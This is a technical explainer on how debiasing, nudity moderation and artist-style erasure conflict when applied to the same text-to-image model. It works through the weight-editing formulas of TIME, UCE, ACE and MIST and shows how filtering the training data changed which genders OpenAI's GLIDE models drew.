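# Conflicts between fairness, content restriction and provenance goals in a single model

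## Three goals imposed on one image generator

A text-to-image model trained to stop producing nudity can end up depicting mostly men. Wei, Li and Marculescu (2024) found in *Fairness Implications of Machine Unlearning* that some methods of removing content increased a model's existing biases by up to six times.

Developers of image generators usually want a model to depict people more diversely, avoid unsafe content and respect where creative work comes from. Pursuing any of these goals means altering the same training data, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or filters, so work on one goal can undo work on another. These conflicts can affect a great many images. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, by OpenAI's own count, people create more than 3 billion images a week with its image models.

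### From prompt to picture

Much of the research on these conflicts used Stable Diffusion 1.x, a family of openly released models from 2022. Its design comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. In training, an encoder compresses each picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent. The training program adds random noise to the latent, and a neural network tries to guess what noise went in. The loss, which training pushes down, is the squared gap between the real noise and the guess:

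$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the real noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction of it, $z_t$ the noisy latent at step $t$, and $\tau(y)$ the text encoder's output for the prompt $y$. A network that predicts noise well can generate an image by starting from pure noise and repeatedly removing a little of the noise it predicts. The diffusion models of 2021 did this for 25 to 1,000 steps. A decoder then expands the clean latent into a full-size image.

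The text encoder turns each token of the prompt (a word or a piece of one) into an embedding, a long list of numbers that stands for its meaning. Layers called cross-attention carry these embeddings into the picture. For every location in the latent the network computes a query vector $Q$ from the image so far, and for every token it computes a key $K = W_K\,\tau(y)$ and a value $V = W_V\,\tau(y)$. The output is

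$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. In words, each location receives a weighted average of the tokens' values, with more weight on tokens whose keys match its query. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, plotted these weights for an image containing a bear and a bird, and the pixels of the bear lined up with the word "bear". They also saw that the layout of an image settles in the early steps.

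Every word in every prompt passes through the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. If the value for "doctor" carries a male appearance, a developer can adjust the matrices until it doesn't. But the embedding of "teacher" passes through the same matrices, so an edit that makes doctors female may make teachers female too. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) warn of this problem with an earlier editing method.

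*EraseAnything++* (2026) describes a shift to newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, in which a transformer processes text and image tokens together. These models predict a velocity, the direction in which to move the noisy latent, whereas older models predict noise.

Image generation inside a chat model departs further from the 2022 design. Previously, a language model wrote a prompt and passed it to a separate diffusion model. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) treats joint modelling of text and images, or "native" generation, as the mainstream approach now. OpenAI brought it to ChatGPT in March 2025 with a model that, according to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), learned from the joint distribution of online images and text. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2025) describe an open model of this kind in *BLIP3o-NEXT*. Its language model predicts 729 image tokens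 one after another, much as it would predict words, and its internal states for those tokens then steer a diffusion model that renders the fine detail. Diffusion is therefore still used, but a capable language model now reads the request first.

### What the three goals are for

Debiasing aims to reduce stereotyping by changing a model so that the people in its images are spread more evenly, or in a chosen ratio, across gender, race or other attributes. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a case in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women although women made up 25% of the training examples. It also cites user studies in which skewed images changed what people believed about real groups.

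Researchers disagree about which ratio to choose. Some aim for parity, such as half women and half men in every occupation, and others want images to match census or workforce statistics. A model that draws half of all firefighters as women meets the parity target but falls far from the workforce one. Images can also meet a target ratio and still portray men and women unequally. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked generators for a man and a woman in the same job and got the gender they asked for, but the man did the work while the woman posed for the camera.

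Moderation means changing a model, or the system around it, so that it does not produce unsafe content such as nudity or gore. Some of this content upsets people who never asked for it, and some of it injures a particular person, as sexual deepfakes do. The developer's policy decides what counts as unsafe, and policies reach well past nudity. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, reports separate results for hate, extremism, self-harm and political images, among other categories. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for version 2.6.)

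Provenance, or where an image comes from, includes whose work or style the image draws on and, separately, whether it carries a mark identifying it as AI-made. Developers deal with style through erasure, which changes a model so that it no longer produces a given concept. A concept is anything a prompt can name and a model can depict, in this case an artist's style. Copying styles harms artists' livelihoods and rights. Gandikota and colleagues point to lawsuits over copied styles, a count of more than 1,800 artistic styles that diffusion models can mimic, and evidence that the models can reproduce some copyrighted training images almost exactly.

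Marking generated images protects viewers who might otherwise mistake them for photographs. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin, and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Provenance here mainly means style suppression, because that changes what the model can depict, often through the same weights that debiasing and moderation use, whereas metadata is attached to a finished file and does not change the model.

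### Five places to intervene

A developer can impose any of these goals by changing the training data or the weights, guiding generation, rewriting prompts, or filtering prompts and outputs.

Developers can start by filtering the training data. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI uses safety classifiers to reduce explicit material in the data and separate filtering to reduce personal information. But the effects of filtering are hard to predict, and a developer who dislikes them has to retrain the model, which is expensive. Gandikota and colleagues cite cases where removing toxic content introduced new biases, and where the removal was incomplete.

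Developers can change the weights of an existing model instead of retraining it from scratch. Unlearning fine-tunes the model to remove a concept or the influence of some data. It trains on a forget set, the examples the model should lose, and often on a retain set, the examples it should keep. Concept editing is the broader term for changing weights so that the model responds differently to chosen concepts. It can also skip training and solve for new weight matrices directly, in which case the developer supplies a preservation list of concepts whose outputs should stay the same. Gandikota and colleagues used one such edit on a single model to diversify its images of professions, moderate nudity and erase artists' styles.

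Changes to a model's weights are harder to get around than a filter, but they depend on the architecture. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) notes that many erasure methods built for older networks do not apply directly to Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. However, *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) found that direct edits of the kind Gandikota and colleagues use did erase objects from FLUX when applied to the embedding layers instead of the attention blocks. ESD, a well-known fine-tuning method, was incompatible because it works on predicted noise, which FLUX does not produce. Results from Stable Diffusion 1.x are therefore evidence about a mechanism, but the same numbers may not hold on a 2026 model.

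Guidance leaves the weights alone and steers the image while the model is making it. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. In the notation of *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026):

$$\tilde{u} = u(\varnothing) + s\,\big(u(c) - u(\varnothing)\big), \qquad s > 1$$

If a component of the prediction is 2 without the prompt and 3 with it, a guidance scale $s$ of 5 raises it to 7. In 2023, Safe Latent Diffusion used the same guidance method for moderation by adding a term that points away from an unwanted concept. Manuel Brack, one of its developers, told CVPR Daily, a conference magazine, that the method passes along "one static, very long text containing all the content we don't want".

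A system can rewrite prompts without access to the model's internals. For example, it can change "a doctor" to "a female doctor" in some share of requests, which varies the images but leaves the model's associations unchanged. Smith and colleagues therefore consider this a superficial patch. Moderation uses a similar technique. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 to turn unsafe requests into safe ones. On prompts written to provoke violations, 6.7% of the images from thinking mode broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026).

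Filters run before and after image generation. OpenAI checks the request before generation begins, then any uploaded images, and finally the generated picture before the user sees it. Such filters are strong when a company runs the model on its own servers, but weak when the weights are openly released, because anyone who downloads the model can switch them off.

### Measuring success and damage

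The simplest measure of debiasing is the deviation from a desired ratio. If 80 of 100 images of "a doctor" show men and the target is 50, the deviation is 0.30. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 diffusion models for fairness, toxicity and privacy together, uses a more general measure that also handles several groups at once. It calculates the distance from an even split across $n$ groups using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and divides it by $\log n$. The result is 0 for an even split and 1 when every image shows the same group. The 80–20 split scores about 0.28. Neither figure means much without a threshold for an acceptable gap, and Smith and colleagues complain that most studies never set one.

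Moderation is measured by the rate of unsafe images, which depends heavily on the prompts and on where in the system the images are counted. In OpenAI's April 2026 test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the ordinary mode produced 3,112 images from adversarial prompts, and graders judged 685 of them to violate policy, a rate of 22.0% for the model. The filters caught 658 of those, leaving 27 and a rate of 0.9% for the product.

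A system that refuses everything has an unsafe rate of zero, so that rate needs to be reported with the over-blocking rate. Over-blocking is refusing or suppressing content that the policy allows. A filter that rejects 12 of 200 permitted prompts has an over-blocking rate of 6%. Smith and colleagues describe a real case in which a system told a user that "a person with bipolar disorder, photo" might break its content policy. OpenAI's cards for versions 2.0 and 2.5 report no over-blocking rate. Editing a model's weights can cause an equivalent problem, when removing one concept also removes harmless ones. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion models* (2025) calls this excessive erasure and includes it among six criteria for comparing 11 methods.

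Researchers use two further scores to check whether an intervention has damaged the model in general. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the statistics of a batch of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. CLIP score uses a separate network, CLIP, to rate how well an image matches its prompt, and higher is better. In tests by Gandikota and colleagues, unedited Stable Diffusion had an FID of 14.49 and a CLIP score of 31.32. Erasing 100 artists barely changed the scores, to 15.09 and 30.08, but erasing 500 damaged the model severely, with scores of 72.40 and 21.06.

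Neither FID nor CLIP score measures fairness. A picture of a male doctor matches the prompt "a doctor", so a model can keep a good CLIP score even if every doctor it draws is a man. An experiment that reports only unsafe images, FID and CLIP score could therefore miss the conflict between nudity removal and gender balance.

### Trade-off, side effect or shared benefit

Goals that conflict in an experiment do not necessarily conflict in principle. In a direct trade-off, every available setting that improves one goal worsens the other. Suppose a nudity filter gives women in swimwear higher scores than men in swimwear. Unless the filter changes, any threshold that lets through more permitted pictures of women will also let through more real nudity. This trade-off comes from the filter, and a better one might remove it. Other trade-offs come from the policy. If the rules forbid all bare chests,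 no technique can also give fair treatment to peoples whose traditional dress leaves the chest bare.

A repairable side effect is damage that pursuing a goal causes but doesn't require. The bias that Wei and colleagues measured seems to be one, since they traced it to the synthetic images used for unlearning and could reduce it by changing the mix of those images. Developers mainly have to notice a side effect like this, without deciding which goal matters more as they would in a true trade-off.

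Fairness and content restriction sometimes support each other. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) tested the ten most downloaded model checkpoints on CivitAI, a site where users share customised image models, with the one-word prompts "woman" and "man". The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. Moderation that stopped the unrequested nudity would also remove a stereotype. This is an inference, because the experiment did not include moderated versions of the checkpoints, and fairness would not improve if the moderated models simply stopped drawing women.

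## One weight edit that diversifies, moderates and erases styles

Gandikota and colleagues introduced their three-goal edit in August 2023 as Unified Concept Editing (UCE). A formula gives the new $W_K$ and $W_V$ in under a minute. Because every goal uses the same formula, the algebra shows fairly precisely where one goal interferes with another.

### TIME and the problem it left

UCE grew out of an earlier editor called TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), which two of the same researchers helped to build. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, looked at what a model fills in when a prompt leaves something open. Given "a pack of roses", Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws red ones. TIME takes that source prompt together with a destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses", and changes the matrices so that the first prompt gives roughly the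 keys and values that the second used to give. It minimises

$$\sum_{i}\lVert Wc_i - W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W - W^{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

where $W$ is either matrix, $c_i$ is the embedding of a token in the source prompt, and $c_i^*$ is the embedding of the same token in the destination prompt. "Blue" has no partner in the source prompt, so TIME discards it, but the text encoder has already mixed some of its meaning into "roses". The second term penalises every departure from the old weights, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. An edit took about 0.4 seconds and touched 2.2% of the model's parameters.

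To reduce gender bias in 35 professions, Orgad and colleagues mapped prompts such as "a CEO" to "a female CEO" and searched for the $\lambda$ at which half the images showed women. They scored each profession by dividing the gap between its share of women and the 50% target by the target. (An 80–20 split scores 0.60 on this scale, where the plain deviation is 0.30.) The unedited model averaged 0.57. Editing one profession at a time reduced the average to 0.28, but editing all of them in one model lost most of that improvement, with an average of 0.48.

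Editing one profession also changed others, especially those with the same stereotype. Editing software developers to include more women also increased the share of women among CEOs. Housekeepers went from 99% women to 56% when edited alone, but only to 83% in the joint edit. Teachers overshot both times, from 85% women to 35% alone and 25% jointly. The penalty term couldn't prevent this because it penalizes change equally in every direction. TIME has no way to specify that developers should change while teachers stay the same.

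### One objective, three targets

UCE adds that missing instruction. The developer supplies an edit list $E$, a preservation list $P$ and a target output $v_i^*$ for each edited concept, and the method looks for the matrix that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum measures how far the edited concepts are from their targets. The second measures how far the preserved concepts have drifted from their old outputs. Both are sums of squares, so the minimum lies where the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

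$$W\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^T + \sum_{P}c_jc_j^T\Big) = \sum_{E}v_i^*c_i^T + \sum_{P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^T$$

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket gives the new weights:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E}v_i^*c_i^T + \sum_{P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^T + \sum_{P}c_jc_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the listed concepts together span the embedding space, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Short lists don't, so Gandikota and colleagues add one preservation term for each coordinate axis. If $P$ contains only these axis terms, weighted by $\lambda$, the formula reduces to TIME's.

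The goals differ only in the target.

| Goal | Example concept | Target $v^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | "Kelly McKernan", an artist | $W^{\text{old}}$ applied to "art" |
| Moderation | "nudity" | $W^{\text{old}}$ applied to the empty prompt |
| Debiasing | "doctor" | $W^{\text{old}}$ applied to "doctor" $+\ \alpha_1$"male" $+\ \alpha_2$"female" |

After the erasure edit, a prompt naming the artist still produces art, but not in any particular person's style. The moderation edit makes the model treat the word "nudity" as empty text.

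How the edit can debias a model is less obvious, because an edited matrix gives "doctor" the same value in every image, and no single value can mean "a woman half the time". But the edit can push the value far enough from "male" that the word no longer determines the doctor's gender. The gender in each image then depends on the random noise at the start of generation. A developer has to find out how far to push the value by generating images and counting the men and women.

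### The debiasing loop

UCE does that counting in a loop. It generates sample images for every profession on the edit list and uses CLIP to label the gender in each. If a profession's shares are all within five percentage points of the desired ones, the loop moves it to the preservation list. Otherwise it sets each $\alpha$ in proportion to the remaining gap. If 89% of doctors are men and the goal is 50%, the gap is 0.39, so the loop adds some of the "female" direction to the target and takes away the same amount of "male". It then recomputes the matrices, generates new samples and repeats until the edit list is empty. (Anyone implementing this from the published pseudocode should check the sign. As printed, $\alpha$ is a learning rate times the current share minus the desired share, which would add more of whatever is already too common unless the learning rate is negative.)

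Moving finished professions to the preservation list avoids sampling them again and is meant to protect them from later edits. In the gender tests, the average deviation was 0.44 for TIME, 0.31 for TIME with a preservation list, and 0.22 for the full UCE loop, so the list and the loop each seem to help.

Gandikota and colleagues write that their procedure "eliminates the mutual effect between concepts", but their own appendix suggests otherwise. The loop is supposed to stop only when every profession is within five points of an even split, which is a deviation of 0.10 on their scale. The final average was more than twice that, and developers ended at 0.51, or about three-quarters one gender. Counsellors are stronger evidence, because they started at 0.06, close enough to even that the loop should have put them on the preservation list in its first round, yet they finished at 0.40. Writers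 went from 0.15 to 0.31. Some of this could come from small validation samples or from differences between the sample prompts and the test prompts. But it is also to be expected, because the formula weighs preserving a concept against its other objectives.

### Why "nurse" moves when "nudity" goes

To see how that weighing works, suppose embeddings have two dimensions instead of 768, with "nudity" at (1, 0), "woman" at (0.6, 0.8), "nurse" at (0.8, 0.6) and the empty prompt at (0, 0). The old weights are the identity matrix, so each concept's output equals its embedding. The first coordinate is the amount of "nudity" in a concept. It is large for both "woman" and "nurse", as it might be in a model trained on web images.

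A developer moderates "nudity" and preserves only "woman". The new matrix has to send (1, 0) to (0, 0), which makes its first column zero. It also has to send (0.6, 0.8) to itself. With the first column gone, the second column must supply all of "woman" from the coordinate 0.8, so it equals (0.6, 0.8) divided by 0.8:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.75\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

This satisfies both requirements exactly, and the loss is zero. But "nurse", which is on neither list, moves to $0.6 \times (0.75, 1) = (0.45, 0.6)$ and loses 40% of its first coordinate. In a real model that coordinate would hold nudity along with whatever else the words have in common, which might include the features that make a nurse look like a woman.

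The developer notices and adds "nurse" to the preservation list. There are now three requirements in a two-dimensional space, and the first two had already fixed every entry of the matrix. The formula has to compromise:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.96\\ 0.96 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0.96\\ 0.96 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.07 & 0.89\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Concept | Before | Preserving "woman" | Preserving "woman" and "nurse" |
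|---|---|---|---|
| "nudity" | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.07, 0) |
| "woman" | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.76, 0.8) |
| "nurse" | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.45, 0.6) | (0.59, 0.6) |

About 7% of "nudity" returns, and "nurse" gets back less than half of what it had lost. "Woman", which was exactly right before, now contains more of the nudity direction than it did in the unedited model. An edit meant to reduce nudity has made "woman" slightly more sexual because the developer asked to protect another word.

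*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* compares this to fitting a straight line through scattered points, where the line that minimises the total error may pass through none of them. It also proves that a preserved concept must move by at least some fraction of the distance that the edited concept moves. This fraction grows with the overlap between the two concepts. In the compromise above, "nudity" moves by 0.93 and "nurse" by 0.21, so the fraction for "nurse" is 0.22.

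In a real embedding with 768 dimensions, three requirements can all hold exactly as long as no concept is a mixture of the other two. If "nurse" has a small component in a third dimension, making it (0.8, 0.48, 0.36), there is a matrix that sends "nudity" to zero and leaves both "woman" and "nurse" unchanged. But the same matrix sends (0, 0, 1) to (1.22, 0, 1). If that third axis happened to be "hospital", which is on neither list, hospital scenes would acquire a strong pull towards nudity. Extra dimensions make it possible to meet the requirements for the listed concepts, but the edit may still distort other concepts that nobody is checking.

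UCE's axis terms discourage extreme cases like this one because they penalise change in every direction. They also bring the compromise back, because any change to the matrix leaves an error in at least one of them. In *SPEED*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the preservation error of this kind of least-squares editing has a lower limit above zero, and they argue that these errors build up as a developer adds more concepts to erase. A joint edit adds many such concepts, and the professions it has just balanced are among the concepts that can drift.

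### The joint experiment

Gandikota and colleagues edited one copy of Stable Diffusion to erase 100 artists' styles, debias 35 professions and moderate unsafe content. The edited model's average gender deviation was 0.27 (about a 64–36 split between two genders), compared with 0.67 (about 84–16) in the original model and 0.22 (about 61–39) in a model that they only debiased.

So the other goals reduced the fairness gain only a little on average, but the effect varied a good deal between professions. Of the five professions that Gandikota and colleagues list individually, three were closer to even in the joint model than after debiasing alone, including doctors, who improved from 0.20 to 0.09, and analysts, who improved from 0.20 to 0.03. Cooks got worse, from 0.03 to 0.14. The five average about 0.09 in the joint model, so the remaining thirty or so must average about 0.30 to produce the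 overall figure of 0.27.

To measure nudity, the researchers generated 4,703 images from I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and counted how many an automatic detector flagged. The joint edit reduced nudity by 58% compared with the original model, while UCE's nudity edit alone reduced it by 49%. ESD-u, a version of the ESD fine-tuning method that retrains everything except the cross-attention layers, reduced it by 64% but distorted unrelated images about twice as much as UCE's nudity edit did.

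Strangely, the edit got better at its first task when two more were added, and Gandikota and colleagues don't explain why. The goals may have helped each other. Alternatively, a heavily edited model may draw fewer recognisable bodies or fewer women, so the detector finds less nudity. The appendix breaks nudity down by body part, but the team did not count the women and men the joint model drew for the nudity prompts, so the published results can't separate these explanations.

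The evidence that one edit can serve three goals includes scores for only two of them. For the third, erasing the styles of the 100 artists, the main text and appendix give only sample pictures from the joint model. They also give no FID or CLIP score for that model.

Later tests of UCE on larger models do split nudity by sex, although they cover only the nudity edit. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) reports that on FLUX, detections fell from 161 to 39 in the female category (76%) and from 38 to 12 in the male category (68%). *Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) reports that on Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 successor to the 1.x models, exposed female breasts fell from 24 to 13 and male ones from 8 to 5. Female nudity fell by a slightly larger percentage in both cases, but the male counts are tiny. Neither team reported how many women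 were still in the pictures, so these counts can't distinguish women who gained clothes from women who were turned into men.

### Gender and race edits affect each other

Even without the other two goals, debiasing a model by race can skew its gender ratios. To diversify a profession by race, UCE adds directions such as "black" or "asian" to the profession's target. Each direction comes from a text embedding, so it carries everything the model associates with that phrase. Gandikota and colleagues found that 48% of images of "a black person" were male, compared with 96% of images of "a native american person". If an edit made one in five doctors Native American in a gender-balanced set, and 96% of those were male while the rest stayed balanced, men would make up 59% of the whole set.

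Words with no obvious link to gender can do the same. Half of the images of "person" were male, compared with 88% of the images of "successful person". Images of a profession that are balanced by gender may not stay balanced once a user adds an adjective to the prompt.

The race results are hard to assess for other reasons. The team considered automatic race labels too unreliable and judged those images by eye, so there is no figure for race comparable to the 0.22. Their list of target groups also names "American Indian" and "Native American" separately, although the two terms usually refer to the same peoples. An even split across the five names on the list would give those peoples two-fifths of the images.

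In *MIST*, Yesiltepe, Akdemir and Yanardag (2024) try to handle gender, race and age together. They object that UCE's preservation list has to be written by hand, noting that debiasing a single profession such as "firefighter" came with a list of 225 professions to protect. Their alternative uses the end-of-text token in CLIP's text encoder. The encoder processes a prompt from left to right, so only this token's embedding can summarize the whole prompt. They found that swapping in the end token from "a woman with lipstick" added lipstick to a picture of a woman without changing much else.

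MIST therefore edits the matrices using only end tokens. For a single attribute it minimises

$$\lVert W c_g - W c_s\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W - W^{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

where $c_s$ is the end token of "a nurse" and $c_g$ is the end token of, say, "a female nurse". To cover several attributes at once, it stacks the differences $c_g - c_s$ for each combination into one matrix and shrinks them all together, and it stops when the images are evenly balanced. This deals with combinations such as Black women directly, without treating gender and race one after the other. It does not remove the overlap problem, however. Every prompt has an end token, the end tokens of similar prompts are presumably similar, and the only protection for everything else is the same general penalty that TIME used.

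### What later editors changed

Much of the work since UCE has tried to make preservation a strict constraint rather than a soft one. *ACE* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) does this by restricting the edit to a null space, the set of directions orthogonal to every preserved embedding. If $\Delta$ is the change to the weights and the matrix $C$ holds the preserved embeddings, ACE requires $\Delta C = 0$. Preserved concepts then keep exactly the same keys and values, however strong the edit is.

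The attention calculation combines keys and values from all the words in a prompt, so a leftover trace of an unsafe concept can still affect a harmless one. ACE therefore adds a second step, which removes from the new key targets anything that overlaps with the preserved concepts' values, and from the new value targets anything that overlaps with their keys.

ACE's advantage over UCE is largest for long edit lists. After 1,000 erasures, both methods had cut the share of nude images from 14% to 2%. But UCE's CLIP score on ordinary prompts had dropped from 31.43 to 22.10, and ACE's only to 29.20. Image quality fell under both methods, with FID rising from 14.37 to 69.17 under UCE and to 47.36 under ACE. In another test, Wang and colleagues erased objects and checked whether the model could still generate related ones, such as trucks after the removal of "driver". A classifier recognised the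 related object in 53% of ACE's images and 3.5% of UCE's, compared with 88% of the original model's.

There is less evidence on fairness. Wang and colleagues report gender deviations for five professions, averaging about 0.12 for ACE and 0.17 for UCE. They tested bias, nudity and style separately and did not repeat the joint edit, so their results show that ACE is better at each task but don't show that the tasks combine well.

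Null spaces can leave too little room for edits. In the two-dimensional example, "woman" and "nurse" together use up every direction, so a strict rule would forbid any edit and "nudity" would stay where it was. The same problem occurs in real models. Li and colleagues explain that the room left for editing is the number of dimensions minus the number of independent directions on the preservation list, so a long, varied list can leave almost no room. Editors then have to treat some lightly used directions as if they were empty, which damages the concepts that use them.

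SPEED shortens the list of concepts to protect. It calculates how far each candidate would move if unprotected, and keeps only those that would move more than average. That is sensible for objects and characters, but it may suit fairness less well. The filter measures movement in the model's internal numbers, so it would drop a profession that moves only a little, even though that small movement could change the profession's gender ratio a lot.

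The editor in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* also confines its changes to the null space, yet on Stable Diffusion 1.4 recognition of the other objects fell by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 under UCE. The paper attributes this loss to the rule protecting a word's embedding only in isolation, while in a real prompt the encoder adds information about the word's position and mixes in its neighbours. Editing FLUX at the embedding layer, before that mixing, reduced the loss to 0.6 points. UCE lost only 2.2 points there, but 24% of its images still showed the erased object, compared with 1% for the double-projection editor.

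*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman et al., 2026) presents a softer editor, CARE, which removes the target from the values during generation and leaves the weights unchanged. When removing the target, CARE gives less weight to any component that matters for the concepts it should keep.

On larger models, UCE can have the opposite problem of making edits that are too weak. The key and value matrices have 19 million parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in Stable Diffusion XL. Novello and Tonello argue that UCE spreads its change so thinly over the bigger matrices that the concept survives. In their test on Stable Diffusion XL, UCE reduced the number of nude images only from 61 to 37, and increasing its strength did not help with style erasure. Their version adds a penalty that forces most entries in the edit to zero, so that fewer weights change but each changes more. It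 reduced the number of nude images to 16, but it also did more damage to neighbouring styles. Erasing Van Gogh reduced the share of recognisable Picassos from 100% to 58%.

Gandikota and colleagues solved for all their goals at once, but a company is more likely to fix bias in one release and receive a request to remove an artist months later. Kumar and colleagues compared simultaneous and sequential edits on Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Infinity, a model that generates images piece by piece instead of by diffusion. When they removed up to ten styles one after another, UCE's combined score for removal and preservation fell much more sharply than when they removed them all at once. Each new edit takes the current weights as $W^{\text{old}}$ and so tries to preserve the errors of earlier edits, which may explain the drop.

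Their alternative, BLOCK, replaces the layer between the text encoder and the image generator with one that splits each prompt into separate features, then redirects the features that belong to an unwanted concept. The order in which concepts are removed doesn't affect the result. On FLUX, BLOCK reduced nudity detections from 605 to 153, compared with 173 for UCE, and did less harm to image quality. But BLOCK can only remove concepts, while debiasing has to add an attribute in a measured amount. Kumar and colleagues also tested it only on styles, objects and unsafe content, not on who appears in the pictures.

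## Filtering training data changes who the model depicts

Weight edits such as UCE start from a model that has already learned to draw nudity. A developer can instead filter the training data so that it contains fewer nude images. This avoids the problem of shared matrices, but the filter discards whole pictures, including the people in them. If most of those people are women, the model learns from fewer images of women.

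### Why a filter can remove more women than men

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, and that 10% of the women's pictures and 4% of the men's are sexual. A filter that removes only the sexual pictures, and all of them, leaves 900 pictures of women and 960 of men. If the filter also wrongly discards 5% of the harmless pictures of women and 1% of those of men, 855 and 950 remain, and women's share falls from 50% to 47%. A better classifier would keep the harmless pictures, but it wouldn't change the gap between 900 and 960, because that comes from the source data.

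There is evidence for both causes. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) examined LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, and found that ordinary search words such as "Latina", "Desi" and "nun" returned sexual pictures. *SoUnD Framework* (2023) looked at how the same collection represents queer people and warned that filtering out sexual content may remove nearly half the instances of some identity terms. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* cites 2024 work by Leu and colleagues in which classifiers wrongly flagged pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men.

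It is hard to tell from a classifier's own scores whether a category of images really contains more sexual pictures or the classifier has learned to treat young women as a sign of sexual content. *Large image datasets* (2020) scored more than 1.3 million images with a classifier and found the highest averages in categories dominated by young women, such as bikinis, which either cause could explain.

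### OpenAI's two GLIDE models

OpenAI ran into this problem in 2022 while preparing its image generator DALL·E 2. It had trained classifiers to find sexual and violent images and set them to catch nearly all such images, even if that meant many false alarms. OpenAI reasoned that a developer can always teach a model more later, but making it forget is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images didn't violate the content policy.

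To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", where the unfiltered model drew more men than women, the filtered model drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected both causes above.

It then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would make up 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.94), or about 48%, of their combined total afterward.

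That shift is probably too small to explain the pictures of CEOs by itself. If women had been 20% of the CEOs in the original data and the filters had removed them at the average rates, they would still have been 18.6% of those left. The filters may have removed women in business clothes at a higher rate than women in general, or guidance may have exaggerated a small difference in what the model had learned. Part of the change could also be chance, which is hard to rule out because OpenAI published no counts for the CEO images.

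### Reweighting the pictures that remain

OpenAI corrected for the filter's effect by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Its example was a dataset of half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two cats remain for every dog. Multiplying the training loss on each dog picture by 2 has the same effect as showing every dog twice, and restores the balance.

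With real data nobody has a list of the categories that need correcting, so OpenAI trained another classifier to find them. It drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, and the classifier had to guess which dataset each image came from. The weight of an image $x$ is

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

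This works because of Bayes' rule. Write $p_u(x)$ for how common an image is in the unfiltered data and $p_f(x)$ for how common it is in the filtered data. With equal samples from each, the ratio of the two probabilities equals $p_u(x)/p_f(x)$. Weighting the loss $L$ by this ratio gives

$$\sum_x p_f(x)\,w(x)\,L(x) = \sum_x p_u(x)\,L(x)$$

so training on the filtered images imitates training on the unfiltered ones. In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the original data and 1/3 of the filtered data, for a weight of 1.5. Cats make up 1/2 and 2/3, for a weight of 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat.

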